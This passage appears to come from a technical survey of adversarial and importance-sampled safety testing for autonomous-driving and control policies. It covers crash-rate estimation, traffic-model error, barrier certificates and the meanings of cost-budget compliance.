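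The car driven by the learned policy crashed in 4.6% of the altered tests. In simulated natural traffic, it crashed about once in 1.5 million miles, or once in 6 million tests. Without weights to correct for the alterations, the estimated crash rate would have been almost 300,000 times too high.

### Crashes that the stand-in models miss

Poor stand-in models can make a short test misleading, even though they do not bias the estimate. If the models assign a dangerous manoeuvre zero probability of causing a crash, the environment doesn't make it more frequent, and the resulting crashes occur only at their natural rate. Suppose the first car had another such weakness that caused one crash per million tests, about twice the rate of all its known crashes. Only about 8% of runs of 87,400 tests would include a crash of this kind. In the other 92%, the estimate would miss two-thirds of the true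 crash rate, yet its margin of error would still be narrow.

Feng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the rates of five types of crash in natural and altered traffic. For the learned car, the weighted rates agreed within the precision of the test. The comparison needed the enormous simulation of natural traffic that the method is meant to avoid, so a developer can't repeat it for every new policy.

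### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a neural network that chooses the probability of attack at each moment. The network receives a reward only when the tested car crashes, and the reward is always negative:

$$r=-\,W_\pi\,W_b ,$$

where $W_\pi$ is the crash's weight under the network's own attack probabilities and $W_b$ is its weight under the rule that collected the training data. On average, this reward is the negative of the mean squared contribution of a test to the estimate. Maximising it therefore minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate. Most adversaries in this field try to cause as many failures as possible, and this one tries to measure the failure rate precisely.

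The training is "dense" because the algorithm removes moments when no manoeuvre could affect the risk of a crash. In the basic highway task, it removed 99.78% of the time steps. The finished environment needed about 91,000 tests of 400 metres, while natural traffic needed 190 million. For trips of 25 kilometres, about the length of an average American commute, it reduced the testing needed by a factor of about 940.

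The raw and weighted results again differed greatly. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of the generated tests and 0.000016% of the natural ones, a 20,000-fold difference. After weighting, the overall crash rates agreed within the test's precision, as did the types of crash, the impact speeds and the near misses.

When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data, the final estimate was too low, even though a rising crash rate in training had suggested progress. They explain that a network trained this way can learn to avoid the crashes that are hard to evaluate, so the test misses them. They solved this by collecting data with a separate, fixed rule that attacks with a probability of 1%. An estimate that is too low could make an unsafe policy appear to stay within a cost budget.

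They also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The estimates reached the target precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, about 100,000 times fewer than natural testing would have taken. But they simplified the traffic models for these tests, because the detailed models would have required around 10,000 laps. The track results show that the method works with a real vehicle, but not how often that vehicle would crash on public roads.

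### Errors in the traffic model

"Unbiased" here means that the estimate matches the simulated natural traffic on average. Whether it matches real traffic depends on the model $P$. In the 2021 experiment, $P$ came from recordings of daytime highway driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 metres per second. The model assumes that vehicles choose their manoeuvres independently at each step. It leaves out weather and other conditions that affect what the car's sensors detect.

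Ding and colleagues distinguish between model error and sampling error. More simulation reduces only sampling error. In the driving example, suppose drivers cut in during 1.9% of episodes, but the model puts the rate at 1.2%. A perfectly weighted test of the assertive policy would then converge on a cost of 0.0090. The policy would pass with a budget of 0.01 even though its real average cost is 0.01246, and more tests would only make the designers more confident in the result.

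The traffic in common simulators is still a weak point in 2026. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular platforms either replay recorded trajectories or use simple rules that poorly reproduce the variation among individual drivers. For a similar reason, Feng and colleagues rejected standard driver models for their highway traffic after comparing the models' speeds and gaps with recorded ones. An adversary makes such errors more serious because it concentrates on unusual manoeuvres, whose true probability is hardest to estimate.

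### Barrier certificates

In work published in June 2026, Prashant and Easwaran choose new training scenarios using the gap between their upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safety violation.

A barrier certificate is a function that defines a region of states. A policy that starts in this region should behave safely and stay inside it. The method builds two such certificates.

1. It trains a policy in the ordinary way and records 1,000 episodes, each labelled safe or unsafe.
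2. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observed state into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a state.
3. In this compressed space, it fits a strict certificate, whose region grows outward from the starting states, and a looser one, whose region shrinks inward. Each has its own violation rate, $\epsilon_1$ for the strict region and $\epsilon_2$ for the loose one.
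4. It finds states inside the loose region but outside the strict one, which Prashant and Easwaran call tentatively unsafe, and generates similar states with the autoencoder.
5. It trains the policy further, either from these states directly or from starting states that tend to lead to them, and then computes both rates again.

The second option in the last step suits simulators that can't start an episode from an arbitrary state. The table compares the method with other uses of the same amount of further training on two standard simulated tasks, controlling a four-legged robot called Ant and balancing a pole on a cart. Reward is on a scale from 0 to 1.

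| Training | Ant, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$ | Ant, reward | CartPole, $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$ | CartPole, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.80 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.43 | 0.91 |
| CoDE, an environment generator | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06 to 0.24 | 0.93 |
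| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Tentatively unsafe states | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.96 |

Training on the generated states gave the narrowest range and the lowest upper figure on both tasks, with close to the highest reward. Additional ordinary training raised the reward but barely narrowed the range. This is encouraging evidence that a designer can use uncertainty about safety to choose scenarios without making the policy overly cautious.

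An upper limit of 0.15 is still fifteen times the driving budget of 0.01, partly because of the number of episodes. If the autoencoder used ten numbers per state, then by the paper's formula 1,000 episodes could not certify a violation rate below about 0.022, even if every episode were safe. At the balanced policy's collision rate, certifying 0.01 would take about 6,700 episodes. The paper also presents $\epsilon_1$ as a lower bound, but the theorem behind it limits the chance that the true violation rate is higher than $\epsilon$, so it supports an upper bound. The ranges are therefore more useful for comparing training methods than as literal limits on risk.

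The larger difficulty is the assumption that training episodes from each starting state represent deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial, but for a cost budget in traffic it is in dispute. If the training episodes contain too few cut-ins, the certificate will be too optimistic, and a larger sample won't correct it. The assumption also concerns each starting state separately, while the overall violation rate depends on how often each one occurs. The second phase of their method deliberately changes those frequencies. Episodes used for the final certificate would therefore have to begin from the states where the policy will start in deployment, in the same proportions.

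### Three claims about compliance

The claim that a policy trained against an adversary "meets its cost budget" could refer to the adversary's scenarios, a realistic mix that the policy has not trained on, or every mix within a stated range. The invented driving policies show how much results can differ among the three. In the table, the adversary's mix is half routine driving and half cut-ins. The range covers every mix with at most 5% cut-ins and 0.1% unavoidable collisions, with routine driving for the rest.

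| Policy | Cost on the adversary's mix | Cost on the deployment mix | Highest cost in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.251 | 0.0125 | 0.0279 |
| Balanced | 0.051 | 0.0049 | 0.0079 |
| Timid | 0.0105 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |

With a budget of 0.01, every policy fails on the adversary's mix, while the balanced and timid policies pass on the other two measures. A policy can therefore fail under attack and still stay within budget in use. Passing under attack implies passing in use only if the adversary has found the highest-cost scenarios. In one of the FREA experiments, training against an unrestricted adversary slightly reduced collisions under attack but increased them in ordinary traffic.

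The claim about a range is the most useful of the three to a designer who has only a rough estimate of the deployment mix, and testing it need not take many more episodes. For the balanced policy, the highest cost in the range is 0.0021 below the budget. With the best allocation, about 3,000 episodes would make that gap two standard errors wide, and about 780 of them would be cut-ins. The routine episodes would contain only four or five collisions, so a careful test would use more episodes.

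Published experiments address parts of this question. The CAT and AlignADV experiments had no cost budget, and TCRL's attacks changed the robots' observations instead of the scenarios. Bossens and Nitanda came closer to testing the third claim by evaluating constrained policies under several levels of distortion, but they used small control problems and scores that combine reward and excess cost. None of these studies both trains a policy with a cost budget against a learned scenario adversary and reports its compliance in all three senses, though another study may.
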